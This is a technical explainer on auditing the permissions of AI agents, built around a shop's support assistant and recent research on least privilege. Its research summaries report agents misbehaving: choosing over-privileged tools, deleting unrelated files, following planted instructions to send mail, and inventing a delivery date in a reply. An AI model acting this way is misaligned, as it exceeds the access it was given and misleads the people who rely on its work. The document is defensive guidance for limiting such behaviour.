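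After a change of model, prompt or tools, the auditor should restart the count or discount the older tasks. Suppose the shop switches models on day 80. About 133 of the 1,200 tasks came after the switch, and a bound based on those alone is 3 ÷ 133, or 2.3%. If the shop thinks the new model behaves much like the old one, it could count each older task as a fraction d of a task:

effective n = new tasks + d × old tasks

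If d is a quarter, the effective n is 400 and the bound is 0.75%. Choosing d is a judgement, so the auditor should report the value used. Restarting the count weakens the evidence that a permission is unnecessary. The shop should still keep the old log after a restart, because it shows which permissions the work has used before.

### Checking a grant against a later period

An auditor can also test a prediction on data that played no part in making it:

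1. Split the log into an earlier and a later period.
2. Build a grant from the earlier period alone.
3. Replay the later period's calls against that grant.
4. Count the permissions that the grant includes but the agent did not use in the later period, and the legitimate calls that the grant would have refused.

The usage log has to be split by time, with permissions chosen from an earlier period and tested on a later one. Many statistical tests split data at random, but Sanders and Yue point out that this ignores changes such as an employee moving to a new job. With a random split, permissions could be based on work done after the move, which a real administrator couldn't have seen when granting them. Sanders and Yue slide the two periods along the log, score each position and average the results.

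False denials deserve as much attention as excess permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that tools for enforcing least privilege should be scored on false denials and user burden as well as on the attacks they prevent.

Suppose the shop builds a grant from the first 60 days, when the assistant used only four permissions, and tests it on the last 30. The assistant ran its first bulk export on day 70 and five more after that. The test would show no surplus permissions and six refused calls. Refusing those calls would have been right because the assistant didn't need the exports, but the refusals look like errors in the grant. The yearly archive and the refund reversal appear in neither period, so the test counts their omission from the grant as correct.

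The test therefore measures how well a grant predicts the next period's use, which isn't the same as need. It still works well for identifying grants that would disrupt routine work and for showing whether a longer window would have helped. If the number of refusals jumps from one period to the next, the agent may have changed.

After an organization tightens a grant, its log will contain few uses of the permissions it removed, because the agent could no longer use them. Unless the log also records refused attempts, each new audit will seem to confirm that those permissions weren't needed. An agent that no longer sees a tool may never try to call it, so the count of refusals can also understate the need.

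### Policies mined from cloud logs

Sanders and Yue (2018), in *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services*, defined the problem as a balance between the risk of granting too much and the effort of correcting a grant that is too small. They compared three ways of generating policies on 5.2 million AWS log entries. Sanders and Yue (2020), in *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System*, a patent application, explain methods of all three kinds:

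- The naive method gives each user the permissions that the user exercised during the observation period.
- The clustering method groups users with similar activity and gives each group everything that any member used.
- The third method trains a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no rules learned from past logs, to predict whether to grant each permission. Its inputs can include the service, the day of the week and the verb in the action's name, such as "Delete".

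The naive method, which is essentially a simple audit of unused permissions, did quite well when the aim was to balance the two kinds of error equally.

Their 2019 study used 16 months of logs from a software company whose 38 users worked under a policy that allowed everything. This made the logs unusually informative, because the policy didn't block anything people tried to do. Instead of listing permissions for each user, the software looked for rules based on attributes such as the user, the service, the region and the program that sent the request. It worked as follows:

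1. It found combinations of attributes that occurred together in at least 10% of the log entries that no rule yet covered.
2. It scored each combination as a possible rule. The score rose with the share of remaining entries that the rule covered and fell with the amount of unused access it would allow.
3. It added the best rule to the policy, set aside the entries that rule covered, and repeated the process until none were left.

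Sanders and Yue removed or grouped attributes whose values rarely repeat, because a rule built on them would fit only past activity. For example, they replaced internet addresses with the US state or country they came from, after the company's administrators said users changed addresses often. The shop has the same problem with order numbers.

The study compared the methods by plotting success rate against over-privilege rate, the same measures calculated earlier for the shop, and finding the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. The attribute rules scored 0.997 with a 30-day window, and the naive method, tested with windows of three to 120 days, scored 0.927. With 30 days of logs, the rules granted more of the access that people later used than the naive method did with 120.

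A longer window didn't steadily improve the attribute rules:

| Days of log used to build the policy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.9963 |
| 15 | 0.9985 |
| 30 | 0.9993 |
| 45 | 0.9991 |
| 60 | 0.9987 |

Longer windows generally allowed more of the later calls but also granted more unused access. These differences are small, partly because the success rate mostly reflects frequent operations. The company logged about 290,000 events a month, so even a policy with a 99.9% success rate would refuse about 290 of them. Rare jobs like the shop's archive could be among those refused, so the table is weak evidence that 30 days of logs is enough for such jobs.

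Sanders and Yue also left out automated identities, which behaved so consistently that good policies could be derived directly from their logs. Most agents probably behave less consistently than those identities but more consistently than the 38 people.

### Policies learned from agent traces

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to agents. During a staging phase, when users give the agent only legitimate work, the software learns limits on the order of the agent's tool calls, the form of the arguments it passes, and the ranges of values such as time of day and input length. It then checks each later call against all three.

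They tested it on two applications, one that researches topics and emails a summary and one that diagnoses computer faults. For each, they generated 100 legitimate inputs, used 60 to learn the policy, and held back the other 40, to which they added 10 misleading or malicious inputs.

| | Research assistant | IT support |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading or malicious runs caught | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Legitimate runs wrongly refused | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
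| Legitimate runs stopped because the model made something up | 4 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Abaev and colleagues count only the second row as false refusals, a rate of 10%. For the user, 14 of the 80 legitimate requests (17.5%) failed, although blocking a call to a file that doesn't exist is hardly a fault in the policy. Half of the wrongly refused runs had unusually long inputs or running times. The others followed legitimate sequences of steps that hadn't come up in staging, which they take as a sign that they needed more examples. The 3 ÷ n bound is consistent with this, since a step missing from all 60 staging runs could still occur in up to 5% of later ones.

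The held-back inputs came from the same generator as the staging inputs, so the test provides little evidence about drift. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o mini, the number of legitimate runs that failed because of the model's mistakes rose from six to 37. A company that switched to a cheaper model could see a similar increase.

A single learned rule can also be too narrow in one respect and too broad in another. One rule lets an agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, the earliest and latest times in its staging record, so a legitimate request at 21:00 would fail. Abaev and colleagues describe the same rule as limiting the agent to text files in two folders, but the printed pattern ends with a catch-all alternative that accepts almost any path to a text file.

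A list of used permissions can only grow as the log gets longer, but a pattern inferred from examples can become more restrictive. AgentGuardian's pattern for one tool's input accepted practically any text when it was based on 10 examples. With 60, it was much more restrictive, because the software had enough examples to find what they had in common.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) has a different way of handling records that are missing from the log. It also limits an agent to calls consistent with known legitimate runs, but it tracks whether each argument came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one. At the shop, such a system could let the assistant open an order that isn't in the log because the customer's message gave the number, and refuse an order number that came from a web page. This still depends on which sources the shop trusts, and a customer could give somebody else's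 order number.

*VEPA* (2026) handles change by updating its policy while the agent works. A language model proposes a new rule, and a separate checker that doesn't use a language model verifies it. Replaying earlier cases then shows whether the rule fixes the new failure without breaking behaviour the policy already handled correctly. If the agent's model changes, though, the earlier cases may no longer resemble what the agent does.

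### Pooling usage across similar agents

If one agent's log is too short, the auditor can add logs from other agents that do the same job. Ten shops with similar assistants would have 12,000 tasks between them, which would lower the bound for an unused permission from 0.25% to 0.025%. Google's prediction model also pools data, since it suggests permissions that other users use together.

Pooling can also help with periodic work, but only if the schedules differ. If each of the ten shops runs its yearly archive on an independently chosen date, the chance that at least one archive falls inside a 90-day window is 1 − 0.753¹⁰, or 94%. If they all run it on 31 December, the chance is still 25%.

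Pooling usage across a group risks giving members permissions they don't need along with those they do. Sanders and Yue describe a clustering method in which, if one member of a group has written and another has only read, both get permission to write. They note that this method suits organisations that worry more about blocked work than about excess access.

The surplus grows with the size of the group. Suppose 50 shops run the same assistant, and each assistant has a 2% chance per quarter of mistakenly using any given one of the 13 permissions that the first shop's assistant neither used nor needed. A single assistant would use 0.26 of them per quarter on average. The chance that at least one of the 50 uses a given permission is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, so a shared grant covering everything the group used would include about eight of the 13.

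The auditor can remove most of these accidents by keeping only permissions that at least five of the 50 assistants used. Each accidental one then has less than a 1% chance of being kept. Refund reversal would easily meet the threshold, because each assistant has about a 45% chance of using it in a quarter.

A threshold can't filter out unnecessary calls that all the agents make. If a tool's description recommends bulk export for finding a customer's order, all 50 assistants will probably run exports, and the permission will look essential in the pooled log. Agents that share a model, a prompt and a tool server are likely to make the same unnecessary calls, so 50 of them may provide little more evidence of need than one.

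Deciding which agents are similar enough to pool is also a judgement. AgentGuardian instead writes a separate policy for each agent's use of each tool. A research assistant might read office documents with the same file-reading tool that an IT assistant uses for system settings, and a merged policy would let each of them read both. The safest way for a shop to benefit from other shops' logs without copying their excess permissions is to use the logs to decide which permissions to ask about. If 22 of 50 similar assistants have reversed a refund, the shop should ask whether its own assistant will have to, and it can withhold the permission until the answer is yes.

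## Why a used permission may not be needed, and an unused one may be

Suppose the shop had a log of every call its support assistant made until the day it was switched off, with each call attributed to the right agent. The log would include calls that a 90-day window can miss, such as the yearly archive. The auditor still couldn't determine from the log alone which permissions the assistant needed, because inferring need from use takes four assumptions.

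Anyone who concludes that an unused permission is unneeded assumes that:

- if the work requires a permission, an occasion for using it will come up
- when the occasion comes up, the agent will use that permission

Anyone who concludes that a used permission is needed assumes that:

- the task called for whatever the agent did with the permission
- the agent could not have done it with less access

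Any of these can be false for the support assistant.

### Access for events that may never happen

The assistant's duties include reversing mistaken refunds. If the shop never makes that mistake again, even the perfect log will contain no reversals, but the assistant will still have the duty. Permission to reverse refunds is contingent, meaning that the work requires it only if some event occurs. Access kept for recovery, such as permission to restore the order system from a backup, is also contingent. Ten years without a restore show that the order system has been reliable, but the shop keeps the permission because of what a week without orders would cost.

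If a system can issue permissions on request, an agent doesn't have to hold them just in case. Parkinson and colleagues propose an elastic arrangement in which an agent always holds a small baseline of access and can borrow more for a fixed time, within a limit its owner sets in advance. In related advice, AWS recommends putting broad limits on an agent's role and narrower ones on the temporary credentials for each call. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* adds that an agent can't misuse a credential it never received, however good it becomes at evading controls.

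Access on request changes the earlier comparison between keeping a permission and removing it, because the shop loses only time. Let m be the number of times a year the work requires the permission, and d the cost of each wait. Leaving aside the risk while the agent holds a borrowed permission, standing access is worth keeping when

m × d > expected yearly harm from misuse

If the shop reverses three refunds a year and each wait for approval costs $4, standing access saves $12 a year. Misuse would take back money that customers were owed, and because the assistant reads messages from strangers, the expected loss could easily exceed $12 a year. The shop should therefore grant this permission only on request, even though the assistant's work requires it.

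Sometimes an agent can't wait for a permission to be approved. Suppose a faulty script refunds 300 customers on a Saturday night, and the payment provider cancels refunds only until midnight. If the employee who approves permission requests is asleep, the shop loses the money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists latency among its criteria for judging a least-privilege mechanism. When an agent needs recovery access, the outage may also have taken down the system that issues permissions. And an agent that can't see a tool for cancelling refunds may not know that it could ask for one.

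Automatic approval removes the wait, but it also means that an agent following a planted instruction can get the permission just as quickly. Parkinson and colleagues would limit this by deducting each temporary grant from a budget, deducting more for repeated requests, and refusing dangerous combinations. They leave open how well this would work. In the meantime, the shop could have an employee approve refund reversals and keep recovery access in a separate identity that the assistant doesn't use for ordinary enquiries. An audit will report that identity as entirely unused, so someone will need to know why it was kept.

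### When the agent takes another route or does nothing

If the assistant had run a bulk export for every enquiry, it would never have used its permission to read a single order. An auditor who looked only at usage would then recommend removing the narrower permission and keeping the broader one. Before removing an unused permission, an auditor should check whether the agent has been using a more powerful one in its place.

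An agent can also leave a permission unused by doing its job badly. Suppose customers occasionally write to say that they received a refund by mistake, and the assistant always tells them to phone the shop. Even a perfect log of the assistant's calls would contain no refund reversals, although several were needed. Someone would have to read the conversations to notice the problem.

### Actions that the task did not call for

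*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that do more than a harmless request asked for. Its examples include deleting unrelated files, wiping an old backup of credentials and rewriting settings the user never mentioned. An audit would list the permissions behind these actions as used. Injected instructions can also cause an agent to use a permission, as when a planted message makes it send mail.

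Whether a task called for an action depends on the user's request, which a service's log usually doesn't contain. *SkillScope* describes a skill that analyses a code repository, collects details of the machine it runs on and sends a report to an outside address. All of this is legitimate if the user asked for the analysis to cover the machine and for the report to be sent to that address. If the user asked only for a local summary of recent changes, collecting the machine details and sending the report are excessive. The outside service would receive the same call in both cases.

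### Choosing a more powerful tool than the task requires

The bulk exports are a different kind of error. The assistant had good reason to look up an order, but it used an operation that returned all of them. Yang, Bu and colleagues, in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents make this sort of choice. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, works as follows:

1. Each of 544 simulated scenarios gives the agent a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones.
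2. Every tool can complete the task on its own. Two language models checked this, then two people, and the researchers discarded scenarios that failed.
3. The agent has up to five turns. Lower-privilege tools return temporary errors that have nothing to do with permissions, such as a failed connection.
4. The agent counts as over-privileged if it uses a higher-privilege tool while there is still a lower-privilege one it hasn't tried.

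Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%.

Errors account for much of the use of higher-privilege tools. GPT-5.2 chose one in 53 scenarios, and 48 of those choices followed an error, 13 after it had tried one lower-privilege tool and 35 after it had tried two. In the other five, it chose a higher-privilege tool first. Yang and colleagues suggest that errors make a model less certain that the lower-privilege tools can do the job. Most models were also more likely to use administrator rights or skip a safety check than to act on more users or systems than necessary. The researchers think this is because using those rights or skipping a check directly removes obstacles to finishing the task.

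Training models to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privilege. In one model, it cut the score for harmful behaviour from 67.4% to 10.5%, but the over-privilege rate fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. In another, the harmful score also fell sharply, but the over-privilege rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. The models had learned to turn down harmful requests, which doesn't help them choose between two tools when the request is legitimate.

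The benchmark doesn't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers chose the tools and caused the errors. Some of the choices it counts against a model also look defensible, since a person who had seen two tools fail might well switch to a more powerful one before trying the third. Yang and colleagues leave the cause to future research, so uncertainty after errors is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

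The shop's auditor can check whether each bulk export came just after an attempt to read an order had timed out. If so, making the order system more reliable might end the exports.

A longer log makes it harder to spot unneeded permissions in a list of used ones, because a single use puts a permission on the list. A long enough log would include nearly all the permissions the agent might ever use, whether or not its tasks require them.

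### Teaching agents to use less

If agents chose less privileged tools more reliably, their logs would be better evidence of which permissions they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 544 scenarios, adding each tool's privilege class and cost to its description. This reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, or half. Irrelevant details in the same format didn't have this effect, so the models were responding to the content. On most models, though, the information mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the standard ones had failed.

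Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a penalty for excess authority. Their software scores each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting a wide area and leaving lasting changes. It scores the action before it runs and again from its effects, and keeps the higher value. Each task comes with a limit on every dimension, so that

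excess = max(0, highest score during the task − the task's limit)

The reward rises when the model completes the task and supports its answer with evidence, and falls with excess authority. After training on 1,500 tasks, the number of runs with excess authority fell from 132 to 23 out of 2,896 on the researchers' own new tasks. The model also completed a larger share of tasks, so the drop didn't come simply from the model doing less.

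On ToolPrivBench, the same training barely changed the over-privilege rate, which was 45.2% before and 45.0% after. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half written in the style of that benchmark and half repeated from the first round. The rate fell 6.99 points to 38.1%, from 245 of 544 scenarios to 207. Instructing the retrained model to prefer lower privileges reduced the rate further, to 26.7%.

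The improvement is modest, since the retrained model still chose a tool that was too powerful in 38% of scenarios without that instruction. The evidence comes from one small model and the best of three training runs, and the researchers designed the extra tasks after seeing the weak result. The difference between the two rounds suggests that restraint learned on one kind of task doesn't automatically carry over to another.

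An auditor also can't use the training to find out what an agent needs, because the training requires that information first. The researchers set the limit for each task and acknowledge that their limits rest on judgement. A shop that wanted to train its assistant this way would first have to write down what each kind of enquiry requires.

### What "needed" means

The shop counts reading orders as needed and bulk export as unneeded, but the assistant could answer an order enquiry with either. Call each series of operations that would complete a task a route. An auditor who asks whether a permission is needed could be asking three different things:

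- whether it serves the agent's stated purpose
- whether the agent uses it on the route it actually takes
- whether every route that works requires it

The answers differ for the shop's assistant, whose purpose is to help customers:

| Permission | Serves the purpose | On this agent's route | On every route that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read order | Yes | Usually | No, an export contains the same order |
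| Bulk-export orders | Yes, clumsily | Sometimes | No, reading one order is enough |
| Send mail | Yes | No, apart from one message that nobody could attribute | No, an employee sends the replies |
| Reverse mistaken refund | Yes | Not so far | Yes, when there is a refund to reverse |

Judging need by the agent's stated purpose is the loosest test. Sending mail passes it, even though the shop wants an employee to check every reply. A permission can also be necessary for a request that the agent should refuse. For example, if a customer asks what a neighbour ordered, the agent could answer only by reading the neighbour's order.

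**Every route that works.** This is the strictest test, and it can produce a grant that is too small. If R₁ to Rₖ are the sets of permissions used on each route that works, the permissions common to all of them are

R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … ∩ Rₖ

For an order enquiry with two possible routes, this gives

{read mail, read order, draft reply} ∩ {read mail, bulk export, draft reply} = {read mail, draft reply}

An assistant with only those two permissions couldn't look up an order. It needs permission either to read orders or to export them, but not both. A trial that removes one permission at a time and restores it before removing the next can wrongly suggest that the assistant needs neither, because the other is always available.

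The shop's needed set therefore depends on a choice between two routes, and the shop chose the one that exposes fewer orders. That comparison was easy, but it is harder when a task has several minimal grants.

Usage data comes closest to showing which permissions an agent needs for the route it takes through a task, but the answer doesn't hold for other agents. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the boundary of sufficient access is "not a fixed ground truth determined by the task instruction alone" (quoted in Xu), since different agents solve the same task by different routes. In the paper's benchmark, AuthBench (another benchmark has the same name), a model reads a task and looks at the terminal environment, then writes a policy stating which files an agent may read, write or execute.

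Experiments with restricted agents fit the view that an agent can use a permission its task doesn't require. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict security policies and found that the effect on performance and cost varied by model. The mildest policy only stops the agent from running as root, the account with full control of a machine. If an agent fails a task under this policy that can be done without root, its approach needed root but the task didn't.

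What an agent already knows can also change which permissions it uses, since an agent that knows which files to open has no reason to search a folder. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes a main agent that hands parts of a job to sub-agents, which check satellite images, survey data and legal papers to see whether a boundary change was justified. One model gave the image sub-agent a whole folder and tools for searching it. A model trained to grant less access named two image files and an index file, and allowed only reading. The version with narrower access completed all five rounds of the job, while the other completed four. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the paper's method, so it doesn't show that narrow grants improve results.

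The shop can use this to change what its assistant needs. If the order system offered a search by customer email address, the assistant would have less reason to export anything.

### What usage data does well

Services often keep usage logs anyway, and two auditors who use the same logs, dates and units will get the same list of used permissions. Lists of needed permissions are less dependable because they vary with the person who writes them.

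Asking a model which permissions a task needs isn't a safe substitute. On AuthBench's 120 tasks, which have human-reviewed labels, leading models often left out permissions that the task required and included others that it didn't. More time to reason didn't fix this, and made each model more consistent in granting either too much or too little. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task and list every permission it might require, then check each entry and remove those it couldn't justify. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too little.

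An auditor can start with the log of permissions that real tasks used and question whether each one was needed. The log won't include permissions that the agent needs only in certain situations and hasn't used yet, so the auditor has to add those from the description of the agent's duties.

Usage data is also reliable when the gap is large. The earlier equation linking unused and excess permissions gives a minimum if the auditor leaves out those used without need:

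excess ≥ unused − (needed but unused)

In Google's earlier example, an account held the 5,069 permissions of the Editor role and used four of them, which left 5,065 unused. Even if its work required 100 of those, at least 4,965 permissions, or 98% of the role, would be excess, and the auditor wouldn't have to know which 100 were needed. Any permission the account used but didn't need would add to the excess.

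The minimum is much less informative when the gap between granted and used permissions is small. If an agent has seven permissions and has used five, the other two could easily be for a yearly job and for recovery, so the minimum is zero. The shop's assistant has 15 unused permissions, so an auditor who allows for five contingent ones can say that at least 10 are excess, compared with a true figure of 14.

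### How far each inference holds

| What the log shows | What the auditor infers | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The agent used the permission | The agent could reach it | Nearly certain, if the log attributes the call correctly |
| The agent uses it in many tasks | Removing it would disrupt the agent as it works now | Strong, unless the agent has another route |
| The agent used it | The work requires it | Weak until someone has checked what the agent did with it and whether a narrower permission would have been enough |
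| The agent left it unused over many tasks | Routine work can continue without it | Strong while the model, tools and kind of task stay the same |
| The agent left it unused | The work doesn't require it | Moderate, and weak for recovery access or where the agent used a more powerful substitute |
| The agent left thousands unused | Most of them are excess | Strong |
| The agent left few or none unused | The grant fits the work | Very weak, because needless use gives the same result |

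The shop can improve the weaker inferences by checking the 15 unused permissions against the assistant's duties, including what it should do when something goes wrong, and the five used ones against narrower alternatives. The first check would show that the assistant needs the archive and refund reversal permissions, and the second would show that a narrower permission could replace bulk export.

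Making the two comparisons for 20 permissions takes an afternoon. Doing so for all 5,069 permissions in the Editor role would be impractical, so an auditor would do better to start from a much narrower role and make the comparisons there.

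## Testing a permission before removing it, and reporting the result

The log doesn't show which of the 15 unused permissions the support assistant will need one day, or whether it could work without bulk export. To test a permission, the shop's auditor can ask the assistant's owner about it, rerun old tasks without it, record which calls a narrower grant would refuse, and remove it while someone stands ready to restore it. Removal should come last because it is the only test that puts real work at risk.

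### Asking the owner what each permission is for

Microsoft advises organisations to give every agent a named human owner and a written purpose stating "what it is allowed to do and why". If nobody wrote down the purpose, the auditor has to interview the owner. It is better to ask which task would fail without the permission, when that task will next come up, and how employees would cope for a day than to ask "Do you need this?", because the owner loses nothing by saying yes.

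Suppose the owner of the support assistant names the yearly archive and refund reversals as needs, and also says that the assistant closes issues once a customer is satisfied. But the assistant closed no issues in 90 days, and its instructions don't mention closing them. The owner was describing the work of the support team's employees, who close the issues. An owner can identify a need that has never arisen and so appears in no log, but the auditor should check each claim against the assistant's instructions.

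### Rerunning old tasks

The kind of replay that takes the least work checks recorded calls against the narrower grant. At the shop, a grant without bulk export would block six exports and allow every other call logged as the assistant's. This check doesn't show what the assistant would have done after a call was blocked.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a study of how access policies limit agents that an attacker has misled, separates these two questions. The researchers sample the model's next call once and replay it under four policies, resetting the service each time. If a policy blocks the call, the model gets one chance to recover, but the researchers leave the recovery out of the paired comparison because the model is no longer making the same call under every policy.

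To see the recovery, the auditor has to let the agent do the task again, as *SkillScope* does with single actions. For bulk export, the shop could proceed as follows:

1. Build a test copy of the order system and mailbox as they stood before each of the six tasks with an export.
2. Run each task 10 times with the permission and 10 times without it, because the model's choices vary.
3. Reproduce the order system's faults. If the exports followed timeouts, a copy that never times out would give the assistant no reason to export, and the test would pass for the wrong reason.
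4. Check how the assistant finished each task, as well as whether it did.

The fourth step guards against harmful workarounds. *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) describes an agent that scans a file and checks authorization before uploading a report. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent might use another scanner or upload the file without an equivalent check, and the report arrives in both cases. Because the support assistant can similarly replace single reads with exports, the auditor should test the whole proposed grant as well as each removal.

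*AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents abstain when they should, has useful criteria for judging these runs. When a necessary tool keeps failing and there is no alternative, the agent should report that it can't produce a reliable result. It fails if it makes up the missing information or presents a workaround as complete.

Suppose the assistant answers correctly in 58 of 60 runs with bulk export and 57 of 60 without it. In two of the three failures without export, it tells the employee that it couldn't find the order. In the third, it drafts a reply with an invented delivery date. A difference of one run in 60 is no evidence that export helps, but the invented date is a good reason for employees to keep checking replies.

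None of the 1,200 recorded tasks includes the archive job or a mistaken refund, so replaying them would succeed without either permission. The auditor has to plant a mistaken refund in the test copy and run the archive job early. These tests show whether the assistant can do each job with the permission and whether it fails without it, but not how often the job will come up.

### Logging refusals before enforcing them

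A gateway can check live calls against the narrower grant and record those it would have refused, while letting every call through. The current version of MCP makes this easier because requests sent over HTTP must now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can check it without reading the message body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Checking a rule about arguments, such as one that allows only this customer's orders, still requires reading the body.

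For a permission the assistant hasn't used, 30 days of this logging only extend the observation period. They would add about 400 tasks to the 1,200 and lower the upper bound on how often the assistant needs the permission from 0.25% of tasks to 0.19%.

The logging is more useful for catching mistakes in the new grant. The shop's mail server lists labels before it saves a draft, so a grant that doesn't allow this might break drafting. That call wouldn't pass through a gateway between the assistant and the mail server, so the auditor should also compare the mailbox's own log with the new grant's footprint.

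Logging can't show whether the agent would find another way to do a task, because the agent is never actually refused. A would-be refusal also doesn't prove that the permission is needed, since the assistant's exports would show up as refusals too. During the test, an attacker could still use the permission. If a permission is dangerous and nobody can name a task for it, such as deleting mail, the shop should remove it without this test.

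### Removing permissions in stages

A trial removal tests the real agent on real work. The shop could run it this way:

1. Save the old grant. AWS tells administrators to attach the narrower policy before detaching the old one. Its steps for a policy written directly into a role end with deleting that policy, so the administrator should copy it first.
2. Revoke old tokens, or the assistant may carry on with one of them and the trial will show nothing.
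3. Remove a few permissions at a time, starting with the most dangerous, so that a failure has few possible causes.
4. Name someone who can restore a permission within minutes, and rehearse it. Microsoft similarly advises practising how to disable an agent and undo its actions.
5. Investigate each refusal before restoring anything.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against widening an agent's access after an error without checking that the attempt was legitimate, because nobody revokes the extra permissions later. This check is easy to skip when a customer is waiting. An employee who has to restore access quickly should restore only the permission whose removal caused the error, and set an end date for it.

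The agent's settings for refused requests also affect the trial. *AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, treats refusals as a normal part of operation and offers four modes for handling them. In one, the agent suggests a workaround or asks the user how to proceed. In another, a language model grants the missing permission without asking anyone. That mode would undo a trial removal, and a planted instruction could exploit it.

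A month without complaints is good evidence that routine work can continue without the permission, although the archive might still fail in December. The assistant may also be using another permission to do the same work, so the auditor should investigate any sudden, large increase in its use of a remaining permission after a removal.

### A decision on each of the 20 permissions

The assistant's remaining 10 permissions are in the order system and the issue tracker. The table lists the shop's decision on all 20.

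| Permission | Evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Routine use, serves the purpose | Keep |
| Draft reply | Routine use, serves the purpose | Keep |
| Read order | Routine use, and the alternative is bulk export | Keep, limited to the customer's own orders if the system allows |
| Comment on issue | Routine use, serves the purpose | Keep |
| Bulk-export orders | Six uses, but reruns succeed about as often without it | Remove |
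| Write yearly order archive | Owner names the job, staged run fails without it | Grant only on the day the job runs |
| Reverse mistaken refund | Owner names the duty, staged refund fails without it | Grant on request, with an employee's approval |
| Send mail | Employees send the replies, but no Gmail scope separates sending from drafting | Remove the tool and record unavoidable excess |
| Change labels | No use, no named task | Remove with the narrower mail scopes |
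| Delete mail | No use, no named task, permanent harm | Remove at once |
| View stock levels | No use, no named task | Log for 30 days, then remove |
| View supplier prices | No use, no named task | Log for 30 days, then remove |
| View sales reports | No use, no named task | Log for 30 days, then remove |
| View tracker activity reports | No use, no named task | Log for 30 days, then remove |
| Change order | Employees do this | Remove in the second stage |
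| Cancel order | Employees do this | Remove in the second stage |
| Close issue | Owner's claim conflicts with the instructions | Remove in the second stage, after telling the owner |
| Delete issue | No use, no named task | Remove at once |
| Manage order-system users | No use, no named task, administrative | Remove at once |
| Manage tracker settings | No use, no named task, administrative | Remove at once |

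The assistant's standing access falls from 20 permissions to five (the four it uses routinely and sending mail), and its excess falls from 14 to one. The assistant has no shortfall as long as the two on-request grants arrive in time, which the shop should check with a rehearsal.

### When the provider offers no narrower scope

The support assistant shares its mail server and token with the returns assistant, which has to send mail, so the shop first has to give each assistant its own server and OAuth client. The support assistant's token can then carry only gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, so it can no longer change labels or delete messages. That token could still send mail, and the shop has three ways to reduce this risk.

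The support assistant's tool server can offer reading and drafting but not sending. This protects against planted instructions, but not against someone who takes over the server or steals its token.

A tool server can ask the user to confirm a single action in the middle of a call. Under the current MCP version, the server replies that it requires input, and the application retries the call with the user's answer attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this before running a query that would delete data.

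*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that an agent that retries, delegates or resumes after a crash can carry out an approved action several times, each time with a new single-use token. If an employee approved one $40 refund reversal and the assistant retried it twice after timeouts, the customer could lose $120. To prevent this, the system that issues the tokens has to keep a lasting count of how often the agent has used each approval.

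AWS recommends that agents use credentials lasting 15 to 60 minutes. These help against stolen tokens but not against planted instructions. For the shop's mailbox, the smaller tool server is the most useful of the three, and employees already approve each reply by sending it.

### Starting with few scopes under MCP

Model Context Protocol lists the version dated 28 July 2026 as current. Its authorization rules recommend starting with few scopes and adding more when a call requires them:

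1. The application asks for the scopes named in the server's first refusal or, if it named none, for every scope on the server's published list.
2. When a later call requires more, the server's refusal should name everything that operation requires, so that the user approves once.
3. The application combines the new scopes with all those it has already requested, and asks for the whole set.
4. After approval, it retries the call, but only a few times.

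An application acting for a user should follow these steps, while one acting under its own identity may simply give up.

Whether an agent starts with few permissions depends on the server's developer, who should publish only the scopes that basic functions require. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. An application that falls back on such a list starts with all of them. The same guidance recommends that a refusal also name related scopes that are often used together, which spares the user further prompts but builds in some excess.

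The rules have no step for giving scopes back. According to the Model Context Protocol, combining old and new scopes keeps applications from losing permissions they need for other operations. If the shop's assistant obtained permission to reverse a refund this way, the assistant would keep that permission until the token expired, and the next request would include it again. The shop would have to start a new authorization to return to a small grant.

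The guidance also calls for servers to log each request for more access, including the scopes requested, the scopes granted, and an identifier that links the entry to other records. An auditor can use this log to find which call first led to each added scope.

### Elastic least privilege

Under the elastic arrangement that Parkinson and colleagues proposed in October 2026, an agent borrows permissions and then gives them back. Permissions with more weight have shorter maximum loans. For example, an agent can borrow read permission for up to 60 minutes and write permission for up to 20. The loan ends when the time runs out, when the agent returns the permission, or when its borrowing budget reaches zero.

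A slower process changes the baseline, which is the access the agent always holds. An audit proposes adding a permission if the agent borrowed it in at least θ of its last n tasks, and removing a baseline permission if the agent didn't use it during the review period. Both kinds of proposal go to the owner. An organisation can also let an agent borrow a permission but forbid adding it to the baseline.

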